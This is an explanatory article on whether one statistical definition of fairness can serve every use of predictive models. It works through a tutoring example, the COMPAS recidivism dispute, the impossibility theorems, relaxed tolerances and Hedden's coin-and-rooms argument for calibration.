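# Whether one definition of fairness can serve every use of AI, and how interdisciplinary teams choose among definitions

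## What do group-fairness definitions measure?

Lenders, employers, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use statistical models to predict something about a person, such as whether she will repay a loan, and then act on the prediction. A group-fairness definition requires some statistic of these decisions to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups of people. These are mostly protected groups, whose members share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex or age. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, a field of computer science with close ties to law and philosophy, have proposed dozens of group-fairness definitions. The same system often satisfies one and fails another, so people disagree about whether a single definition could serve every use.

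Hiding the protected characteristic from the model, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, mostly fails. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, blame "redundant encodings", other features from which a model can work out the missing characteristic. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook, give the example of web browsing. A visit to Pinterest is only a faint clue to a visitor's sex, but a browsing history contains many such clues, which together reveal it fairly reliably. So anyone who wants to know how a system treats two groups has to count the decisions it makes about each.

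### The prediction table

Suppose a school wants to offer tutoring to pupils who would otherwise fail the year. A model scores 1,000 pupils in each of two groups, A and B, and the school offers a place to every pupil whose score is high enough. Each pupil then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the school selected her and whether she would have failed without help.

| | Group A | Group B |
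|---|---|---|
| Would fail, selected (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Would fail, not selected (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Would pass, selected (false positives) | 100 | 160 |
| Would pass, not selected (true negatives) | 400 | 640 |
| All pupils | 1,000 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means only that the system selected the pupil. Here, selection helps the pupil, so the harmful mistake is a false negative, a child who needed tutoring and did not get it. In lending, by contrast, a "positive" is often a predicted default, so a false positive is a customer who would have repaid but was predicted to default. Barocas and colleagues call this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

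Every statistic in the debate is a ratio of these cells.

| Measure | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | would fail ÷ all pupils | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate | selected ÷ all pupils | 50% | 32% |
| False negative rate | would fail but not selected ÷ would fail | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | would pass but selected ÷ would pass | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | would fail and selected ÷ selected | 80% | 50% |
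| Negative predictive value | would pass and not selected ÷ not selected | 80% | 94% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all pupils | 80% | 80% |

Error rates and predictive values are easy to confuse because their numerators are the same or nearly so, but their denominators differ. An error rate is calculated among pupils with the same actual outcome. The false positive rate, for example, is the share of children who would have passed anyway whom the school selected. Positive predictive value is calculated among the children the school selected, and is the share of them who needed a place. The model has the same error rates in both groups, yet a place in group B is much more likely to go to a child who did not need one. Group B has 800 pupils who would pass, against 500 in group A, so a 20% false positive rate produces 160 wrong selections in group B and 100 in group A. The model also makes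 fewer correct selections in group B.

The table also requires the school to know which pupils would fail without tutoring, which nobody can observe once a pupil has been tutored. Barocas and colleagues point out that the standard mathematics of classification assumes that a prediction cannot change the outcome, and that extra help for pupils at risk of dropping out breaks this assumption. The school would have to fill in its table from an earlier year in which no one received tutoring. Even then, it would be counting a label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Here the label is a failing grade, which is not quite the same as a need for tutoring.

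### Demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation", and one rule may go by four or five names. But according to Barocas and colleagues, the dozens of criteria reduce to essentially three, and recent technical work such as Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, still starts from the same three. In the formulas below, D = 1 means that the school selects a pupil, Y = 1 means that the pupil would fail without help, G is the pupil's group, and P(… | …) is the probability of the first thing among people for whom the second is true.

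Demographic parity, or independence, compares selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity requires a system to select both groups at the same rate, on the intuition that they have an equal claim to whatever it hands out. The tutoring system fails this test because it selects 50% of one group and 32% of the other. The impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, is 0.32 ÷ 0.50 = 0.64. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact.

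Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. First, it permits a decision-maker to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. The school could satisfy parity by picking its 320 neediest pupils in group A and 320 pupils at random in group B, but on average only 64 of the places in group B would reach a child who needed one. Second, when base rates differ, even a perfect predictor violates parity. A school that knew exactly who would fail would select 500 pupils in group A and 200 in group B, for an impact ratio of 0.4, which is worse than the flawed system's 0.64. To bring the flawed system to parity by raising group B's selection rate to 50%, the school must add 180 pupils, of whom at most 40 would otherwise fail. If it cuts group A's rate to 32% instead, it must drop 180 pupils, and even if it drops all 100 of the unneeded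 places first, 80 children who would fail lose theirs.

These objections, however, assume that the label is correct, and it may be wrong. Demographic parity doesn't use Y, so Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, consider it suitable where the true outcome is missing or unreliable. If teachers had marked group B leniently and passed its struggling pupils, the 20% base rate would understate that group's need, and a "perfect" predictor of the recorded grades would repeat the error. Conditional demographic parity is a middle course that compares selection rates only among people who share some characteristic, such as pupils with the same attendance. The comparison is sound only if that characteristic is a legitimate basis for selection. For example, an employer who sets needlessly high educational requirements,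 knowing that one group meets them less often, will look blameless if only equally educated applicants are compared.

Equalized odds, or separation, compares error rates. Hardt and colleagues define it as the condition that the decision is independent of the group once the true outcome is given:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The formula makes false negative rates equal across groups when y = 1, and false positive rates equal when y = 0. The tutoring system meets both conditions. In either group, a child who would fail has an 80% chance of a place, and a child who would pass has a 20% chance. The rationale is that groups may differ in how many of their members have a claim to selection, but members with the same claim should run the same risk of a mistake. Often only one of the two mistakes matters much. For such cases, Hardt and colleagues offer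 a weaker rule, equal opportunity, which applies the formula only to people with y = 1. For the school, this would mean missing the same share of the children who would fail in each group, with no condition on places given to children who would pass.

Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds always allows a perfect predictor, and it penalizes a model that works well only for the majority. Hardt and colleagues hope this will push decision-makers to collect better data on everyone else. But equalized odds does not guarantee a good system. A lottery that gave every pupil a 40% chance would satisfy it, since its error rates are the same in both groups. A more serious objection is that when base rates differ, the most accurate predictor available will generally have unequal error rates, so equalizing them can make predictions worse than necessary for some group. Barocas and colleagues reply that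 the rule draws attention to who is harmed by mistakes. They concede that it is only as good as the label, but note that the same is true of any model trained on that label. They add that if people cannot agree on an adequate label, it may be right not to use such a model.

Sufficiency compares what a score means. If R is the score,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B), for every score r

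For a yes-or-no decision, sufficiency requires equal positive and negative predictive values across groups, and the tutoring system fails on both. A tutor can be fairly confident that a selected pupil from group A needs help, but a selected pupil from group B has only an even chance of needing it. Grazioso and colleagues observe that independence and separation reflect the point of view of the person being judged, whereas sufficiency reflects that of the decision-maker, who wants predictions to be equally reliable for everybody. Calibration is the form of sufficiency in which the score equals the actual frequency, so 70% of the pupils with a score of 0.7 in each group would fail. The two differ little, because relabelling the scores turns any sufficient score into a calibrated one.

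Ordinary machine learning tends to produce calibration even when developers don't aim for it, provided the model can detect group membership from its data. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict income from United States census survey data for California, Texas and Florida, and found its scores close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. A developer who promises calibration may therefore be promising little more than normal practice.

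A score can satisfy sufficiency even when the decisions based on it do not. Suppose half the pupils in group A score 0.8 and half score 0.2, while in group B 320 pupils score 0.5 and the rest score about 0.06. Suppose also that each score matches the actual frequency of the outcome among the pupils who receive it, so the score is calibrated in both groups. But applying a single cut-off of 0.3 produces exactly the tutoring table, with predictive values of 80% in group A and 50% in group B. A claim that a system "satisfies sufficiency" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether it refers to the score or the decisions.

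In practice no system meets any of these rules exactly, so auditors use a fairness metric to measure how far a system departs from a definition, and choose how large a departure to tolerate. The metric is usually a difference between groups. For the school, it is 18 percentage points on demographic parity, zero on equalized odds and 30 points on positive predictive value. With more than two groups, Grazioso and colleagues take the largest gap between any pair. Small choices in the formula can change the result. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues measure separation by adding the gap in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates before taking the absolute value. If one group's false positive rate were ten points higher than the other's and its false negative rate ten points lower, the gaps would cancel and the metric would be zero, even though the system violates equalized odds.

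### Fairness to individuals, and discrimination in law

All of these rules compare averages, and an average can hide unfairness to a particular person. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar with respect to the task receive similar treatment. They assume a distance d(x, y) between any two people and let the system assign each person a probability of each outcome. The system is fair if, for every pair, the distance between their probabilities is no greater than d(x, y). If two pupils are 0.1 apart, their chances of a tutoring place may differ by at most ten percentage points. A sharp cut-off breaks this rule because two nearly identical pupils can fall on either side of it, so that one is certain to get a place and the other has no chance.

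The tutoring table holds only totals, so it cannot show whether the school meets this standard. That would require information about individual pupils and, above all, a measure of the distance between them. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) sensibly suggests that schools measure likeness by academic preparedness, but somebody still has to decide what counts as preparedness and how to weigh it. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the distance is among the hardest parts of their proposal. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator or a civil rights organization might supply it. Little has changed since then. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues note that the choice requires deep knowledge of the application, but they use ordinary straight-line distance between data points for simplicity. Individual fairness therefore still requires a judgment about which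 differences between people matter, and that judgment is made when someone chooses the distance.

Legal definitions of discrimination do not match any of these formulas exactly. Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in the United States, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A large gap on a fairness metric may be evidence of indirect discrimination, but it does not prove it, because the practice may be justified.

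### The testing debate of the 1960s and 1970s

The debate over group fairness began with employment and university tests, not machine learning. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination by larger employers and by institutions with federal funding, and critics soon asked whether the tests that employers and universities used were discriminatory. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace the resulting dispute among testing specialists and find that most of today's definitions already appeared in it.

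Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition. She called a test biased if a common line for predicting later performance from test scores is consistently too high or too low for some group. When she compared scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, with grades at three colleges, she found little evidence of such bias, but larger studies later found that the SAT overpredicted the grades of Black students. Her criterion is closely related to sufficiency, and the tutoring system does not meet it. With both groups pooled, 68% of the selected pupils and 12% of the others would fail. The true figures are 80% and 20% for group A and 50% and 6% for group B, so the pooled figures are too low for A and too high for B.

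Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness is a property of how a test is used, not of the test itself. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in each group. With need in place of success, the school's ratios are 500 ÷ 500 = 1 and 320 ÷ 200 = 1.6, so it fails this rule too. That same year, Richard Darlington rewrote the rival criteria as statements about correlations and showed that they conflict except in special cases. Nancy Cole proposed what is now called equal opportunity in 1973, and Robert Linn described equal positive predictive value without recommending it. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick had defined equalized odds by 1976, forty years before Hardt and colleagues gave it that name. They rejected it, partly because they believed it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell identify this as an error, and the tutoring table is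 a counterexample because its error rates are equal even though its base rates are 50% and 20%.

Work on such definitions then nearly stopped. Several participants had concluded that each criterion contained a view about what society owes to whom, and that there was no statistical basis for choosing among those views. Testing specialists turned to the narrower problem of finding individual test questions that people of equal ability answer differently depending on their group. In 2001, Cole wrote, "There were no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness." In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) regard the debate as still unresolved after sixty years.

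In 1981, with no public debate, the United States Employment Service began converting job-seekers' test scores into percentile ranks within their own ethnic group. This method yields demographic parity whenever employers apply one cut-off to the ranks. This "race-norming" was highly controversial by the mid-1980s, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

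## Can one system satisfy several definitions at once?

The argument among testing specialists returned in 2016, this time about a tool for criminal courts. COMPAS, made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly when deciding whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 with their new arrests within two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

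| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, score 5 or more | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, score 4 or less | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, score 5 or more | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, score 4 or less | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. The opposite mistake, a low score for someone who did reoffend, was much more common among white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Some critics objected that a cut-off of 5 was too low, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating.

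Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, as the last row of the table shows. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, distinguishes this reply, which concerns the yes-or-no rating, from one by Flores and colleagues about the score itself. Flores and colleagues found that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race. They called this calibration, but COMPAS scores are ranks, not probabilities, so the strict term is sufficiency.

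Both sides calculated correctly. ProPublica compared error rates among people with the same outcome, while Northpointe compared predictive values among people with the same rating. The gap in error rates could have large practical effects. Chouldechova considers a policy under which courts give every defendant rated higher-risk a longer penalty than other defendants. If the difference were a year, her formula implies that Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve, on average, about two and a half months more than white defendants who would not reoffend.

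### Why equal predictive values produce unequal error rates

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected by simple arithmetic. Take any group with base rate p. True positives make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate, and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Among the people selected, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive, where PPV is the positive predictive value. So

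(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing by (1 − p) gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the tutoring table, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 20% for group B. Now suppose the school wants selection to be as reliable a sign of need in group B as in group A, so it aims for a positive predictive value of 80% in both groups while still finding 80% of the children who would fail. Group B's false positive rate then has to be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%, which means the school may wrongly select only 40 of the 800 children in group B who would pass, instead of 160. Group A's false positive rate is still 20%, so the error rates no longer match.

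A different target would not help. If predictive values and false negative rates are the same in both groups, the false positive rates differ only because of p/(1 − p), which is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. Group A's false positive rate must therefore be four times group B's, unless the school makes no false positives. If the school matched the predictive values at 50%, it would have to wrongly select 400 of the 500 children in group A who would pass. It also can't solve the problem by holding both false positive rates at 20% and adjusting the false negative rate. Even if it found all 200 children in group B who would fail, its 160 wrong selections would limit the predictive value to 56%.

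For the COMPAS defendants, p/(1 − p) is 1.06 in the Black group and 0.65 in the white group. If the tool had identified the same share of reoffenders in both groups, with the same positive predictive value, its false positive rate would have been 27% for white defendants, compared with 45% for Black defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica found would have remained.

The recorded base rates were too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in how the journalists built their dataset, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates, so the original finding about error rates still holds. If the error rates stay exactly the same, the identity implies that the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended falls from 61% to about 52%. The conflict remains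 as long as the two groups' base rates differ. A new arrest is also an imperfect label for a new crime, but the arithmetic holds for whatever label the auditor uses.

### The impossibility theorems

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a score equals the actual frequency of the outcome.
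- Balance for the positive class: people for whom the outcome is true have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people for whom the outcome is not true have the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions extend the requirement of equal error rates from decisions to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

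A short proof needs only averages. If a score is calibrated, its average in a group equals the base rate p. Let a be the average score of children who would fail and b the average score of children who would pass. The balance conditions make a and b the same in both groups. Then p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, which rearranges to

b = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)

Since p/(1 − p) differs between the groups while a and b do not, the equation can hold for both only if a = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) make the same argument with a graph of average errors in *On Fairness and Calibration*. Each group's calibrated scores lie on a line whose slope depends on the group's base rate, and the two lines cross only where there are no errors.

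The tutoring scores described earlier show the conflict. They are calibrated in both groups, but children who would fail have an average score of 0.68 in group A and 0.41 in group B, while children who would pass average 0.32 in group A and 0.15 in group B. As a result, a struggling child in group B appears to need less help, on average, than one in group A.

Neither exception helps much. Perfect prediction is possible only if a person's recorded features fully determine the outcome, and collecting more records of the same features would not change whether they do. When base rates are equal, a system can satisfy all three conditions, for instance by giving everyone the same score, but it may still violate them. Kleinberg and colleagues add that the result also applies to scores assigned by people, so replacing the algorithm with a judge would not remove the conflict.

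Other pairs of definitions conflict besides calibration and error rates. Matsui Smola and Smola, building on the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, prove that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds because a group's selection rate, FPR + p × (1 − FNR − FPR), depends on its base rate p. For the tutoring system, the selection rate is 0.2 + 0.6p, or 50% in group A and 32% in group B. With equal error rates and different base rates, the selection rates can match only if 1 − FNR − FPR is zero. The school would then do no better than a lottery, selecting children who would fail and children who would pass at the same rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives the example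 of a bank choosing which mortgage applications to examine. A third of the experienced workers who apply would repay, but only a tenth of the young workers would. The bank meets both definitions by picking 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in each group, so its model is useless for telling them apart. Bargh and colleagues, who work for the Dutch justice ministry's research center, want auditors to compare base rates before relying on demographic parity.

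When base rates differ, demographic parity and sufficiency cannot hold together, even for a perfect predictor. Suppose the school selected half of each group, and 80% of the selected pupils and 20% of the others would fail. Then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of each group would fail, but group B's base rate is 20%. The same reasoning applies to a score. Under sufficiency, pupils with the same score have the same chance of failing in both groups. Under demographic parity at every cut-off, both groups also have the same distribution of scores, so their base rates would have to be equal.

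Only a perfect predictor avoids the conflict between equalized odds and sufficiency. This conflict is a slightly more general form of the one between calibration and balance.

### The Pokémon theorem

Matsui Smola and Smola argue that when groups' data differ, meeting a finite list of compatible criteria cannot justify declaring a system fair. They call this the Pokémon theorem because some other criterion always remains unmet. Unlike the impossibility theorems, it holds even when base rates are equal.

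In this framework, a criterion takes some function of a person's data and compares its average in the two groups. For demographic parity, the function is 1 if the system selects the person and 0 otherwise. The theorem extends to criteria such as equalized odds, which make a similar comparison among people with the same outcome.

The geometric proof uses kernel mean embedding, a technique that represents all of a group's data as one point in a space with infinitely many dimensions, so that groups with different data have different points. Let δ be the arrow from one group's point to the other's. Each criterion is also an arrow, v, and the gap it measures is the dot product of v and δ, which is zero when the arrows are at right angles. If a system passes every criterion on a list, δ is at right angles to all of them, as an upright pole is to both north and east. But δ still has some length,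 because the groups' data differ, so a criterion pointing along δ must measure a nonzero gap.

Matsui Smola and Smola work out which criteria leave the least room for hidden differences, and show that the largest possible remaining difference shrinks as more of these criteria are added. In their experiment on COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after two criteria. But these criteria were statistical patterns that explain most of the variation in the data, not familiar definitions such as equalized odds, so an auditor who has checked two ordinary fairness metrics cannot assume that the remaining difference is as small.

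To conclude that a system passing the list is not fair, one must also assume that every function whose average differs between the groups is a criterion of fairness. This assumption is false. Suppose children in group B live farther from school and the model ignores distance. The gap in average distance is a violation in the theorem's sense. If the school gave every child in both groups a tutoring place, it is hard to see whom it would be treating unfairly, but the gap would still count as a violation because the criterion constructed in the proof depends only on the pupils' data and not on what the school does.

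But some unlisted differences matter. The school could pass its checks on selection and error rates while turning away most foster children in group B and few in group A. A function that is 1 for foster children without a place and 0 for everyone else would reveal this gap, which might be a serious injustice. The gap is mathematically no different from the one in distance, so deciding which comparisons count takes a moral or legal argument.

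The theorem therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a finite checklist cannot show that two groups are alike in every respect. The theorem does not rule out certifying that they are alike in the respects that matter, if people can agree on a limited set of those respects. Matsui Smola and Smola note that d criteria are enough to cover every linear combination of d features. They also recommend that designers choose criteria deliberately for the people a system affects, which presupposes that some criteria matter more than others.

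### Separate demands on the score and the decision

The impossibility theorems apply all their conditions to one output. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) divides the conditions between two outputs, requiring the score to be calibrated in each group and the decisions made by applying a single cut-off to that score to have equal error rates across groups. The tutoring system already meets both conditions at its cut-off of 0.3.

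Whether this is possible elsewhere depends on the cut-off and on how well the data predict the outcome. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that decisions can come from a calibrated score if and only if each group's positive predictive value is at least the cut-off and its negative predictive value is more than one minus the cut-off. This is because everyone selected has a score at or above the cut-off, and under calibration the average of those scores is the positive predictive value. The tutoring decisions pass this test for any cut-off above 0.2 and up to 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.6, group B's positive predictive value of 50% would be too low. To keep error rates equal at that cut-off, the school would have to get more informative data or select nobody.

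They tested their method on the Broward County data, with a cut-off of 0.54. By adjusting the COMPAS scores, they removed the racial gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. This contradicts the speculation that calibration had made COMPAS's unequal error rates inevitable.

In a second test, they imagined a lender using a national survey with more than 1,800 variables to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. They compared people with and without education beyond secondary school. They equalized only the share of creditworthy people in each group who get a loan, so the test covered equal opportunity rather than full equalized odds.

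| Method | Creditworthy people approved, more educated | Creditworthy people approved, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated score with equal opportunity | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Most accurate score without sensitive data | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Compared with the most accurate score, the method helped creditworthy people with less education but hurt those with more, and it raised the lender's loss by about 3%. When sensitive data was left out, both groups of creditworthy people got fewer loans and the lender lost more.

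A drawback of the method is that it adjusts some scores at random, so two people with identical records may end up on different sides of the cut-off. Pleiss and colleagues faced a more severe version of this problem because they required the score to meet both demands. They found that a calibrated score can satisfy only one error-rate condition, such as equal false negative rates. The best way to do this is to pick random members of the group with more accurate predictions and replace their scores with the group's average. They called the result unsatisfactory, since most practitioners in health care or criminal justice would object to randomly withholding information. Reich and Vijaykumar choose the smallest adjustment that works, and in the lending test it barely changed the accuracy of the scores. But an applicant who loses a loan because of a random adjustment may still object, even if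 few others are affected.

Reich and Vijaykumar's scores are also designed for a particular cut-off. If a judge applies a different one, the error rates may no longer be equal. They can design scores for a range of cut-offs, but this makes the scores less accurate and the conditions harder to meet. The decisions also still have unequal predictive values, as Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge. Northpointe defended COMPAS by appealing to the predictive value of its ratings, so the method does not preserve the property the company relied on.

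### Relaxing exact equality

Settling for approximate equality does not always resolve the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or base rates are close to equal. How close these must be depends on how large a gap people are willing to accept.

For demographic parity and equalized odds, Matsui Smola and Smola give an exact limit. Let ε be the gap in selection rates, ρ the larger of the gaps in the two error rates, and Δp the gap in base rates. Then, in each group,

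1 − FNR − FPR ≤ (ε + ρ)/Δp

The left side measures how well the decisions separate people with the outcome from people without it. For the tutoring system, both sides equal 0.6 (the right side is 0.18/0.3), so the school is already at the limit. To reduce its gap in selection rates from 18 points to 8 without separating pupils less well, the school must let an error rate differ between groups by at least 10 points. If the base rates differed by only 5 points, gaps adding up to 3 points would be enough.

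They also computed the best achievable trade-offs on COMPAS data and two sets of income data, splitting each dataset ten different ways. In all 30 cases, making error rates exactly equal did not reduce predictive power for the group whose outcomes were harder to predict. Any loss was in predictions for the other group. This supports equalized odds for people worried about the worse-served group, though any loss to the other group still matters.

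In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) studied how much easier it is to equalize false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values, the three measures at issue in the COMPAS dispute, when small gaps between groups are allowed. On a grid of possible rates, they counted the combinations that kept these gaps within 0, 2, 5 or 10 percentage points. The count rose from 3,640 when no gap was allowed to 199,314 when gaps of up to 10 points were. With a 5-point limit, many combinations qualified as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points. The number of qualifying combinations was highest when both base rates were near 50%.

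They then used five real datasets: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese school grades, Taiwanese loans, diabetes risk in Bangladesh and a United States census survey. These gave 16 outcomes to predict and 32 pairs of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race. For each pair, they varied the number of places and searched for a set of people to select that would keep all three gaps small, even though 30% of those selected were mistakes. For 29 of the 32 pairs, such a set existed for at least one number of places.

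| Outcome | Base rates | Share of people selected for which a solution exists |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default, Taiwan | women 21%, men 24% | any |
| Employment, United States | women 44%, men 49% | any |
| Travel time, United States | 49% to 69% across four racial groups | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes, Bangladesh | women 90%, men 45% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian exam | female 4%, male 11% | none |
| German exam, Ukraine | rural 27%, urban 9% | none |

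This is good evidence that we can learn little from the impossibility theorems about whether modest gaps are achievable. It is weaker evidence that a lender or a school could achieve them, because the search used the true outcomes to decide whom to select, which no real model can do. Bell and colleagues note that if a suitable set of people exists, some model could select it, but they leave open how to find such a model. They also show that the largest gap in base rates is never narrower, and usually wider, when people are divided by both race and sex than when they are divided by either alone, so a tolerance that works for two groups may fail for four.

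Bell and colleagues also find that scarce places make fairness easier, which they explain by noting that a well-calibrated model is right more often when it selects only the highest-scoring people. But a tolerance in percentage points is also easier to meet when the system selects hardly anyone. Suppose the school had only 175 places. It gives 125 to group A, including 100 to children who would fail, and 50 to group B, including 40 to children who would fail. The predictive value and the false negative rate are both 80% in each group. The false positive rates are 5% and 1.25%, a gap of less than 4 points, so the school passes a 5-point test on all three metrics. Yet it misses four out of five children who need help, and a child in group A who would pass is still four times as likely to be selected as one in group B. That difference hardly matters for tutoring, but it would matter if selection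 meant jail.

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, prefers to compare groups by the ratio of their rates, because a small difference between two low rates can hide a disproportionate harm. Whether a tolerance is set as a difference or a ratio therefore matters as much as how large it is. Under a ratio test, shrinking the program does not help the school, because the identity keeps the two false positive rates at four to one whatever the program's size.

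Than also shows that relaxing the conflict between definitions leaves other obstacles in place. If even the best possible model is wrong about 20% of the people in one group, equalizing the two groups' overall error rates means an error rate of at least 20% in both, even if the model could have reached 5% in the other group. A model too simple to capture the patterns in one group can produce a similar gap. These limits apply even when a designer pursues only one definition.

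Someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Bell and colleagues recommend fixing the tolerance in advance, in consultation with stakeholders and subject experts. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, go further and want developers to keep conflicting metrics, each with its own band of acceptable values. They argue that each metric expresses a view of fairness that some people hold, so dropping one leaves those people unrepresented. That is a reasonable argument for reporting several metrics, but choosing the bands raises the same disagreement again. A wide band for false positive rates and a narrow one for predictive values would favor Northpointe's side, just as dropping false positive rates would. Whoever sets the tolerance therefore also decides the 2016 dispute over COMPAS. With a 5-point tolerance, COMPAS passes on positive predictive value, where the gap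 is 4 points, and fails on false positive rates, where it is 21. With a 25-point tolerance, it passes on both.

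## Is one definition morally right everywhere?

The impossibility theorems prove that several definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once, but not that fairness requires all of them. If it requires only one, a system that satisfies that definition is fair even if it violates the others, so there is no dilemma. Several philosophers take this view, and they usually choose calibration.

### Coins and rooms

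In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden describes a prediction rule that seems perfectly fair and checks which definitions it violates. If a perfectly fair rule can violate a definition, fairness does not require meeting that definition. Any rule for predicting human behavior would be too controversial for this test, so his rule predicts coin flips.

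Each person receives a weighted coin and a place in room A or room B, both at random. Every coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads, and the task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The rule is to use the number on the label as the person's score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. The prediction depends only on the relevant fact, not on the room, and no other rule could be expected to predict as well.

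Hedden puts 20 people in each room. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 10 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. With heads as the positive outcome, the results for his eleven criteria are as follows.

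| Statistic that should match | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of heads at each score | equals the score | equals the score |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
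| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The rule satisfies calibration within groups, in the first row, and fails the other ten criteria. It treats everyone alike, but it makes more mistakes about people in room B because their coins are all close to 0.5 and so harder to predict than those in room A, most of which are far from 0.5. The failed criteria include equal positive predictive value, which Northpointe cited in defense of COMPAS, and equality of the error rates that ProPublica cited against it.

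Hedden also gives a version without coins, in which a calibrated algorithm predicts loan defaults or new crimes. He then assigns the people it scores to the two rooms at random. Past injustice may have shaped their records, but the algorithm does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room, even though it can fail the same ten criteria.

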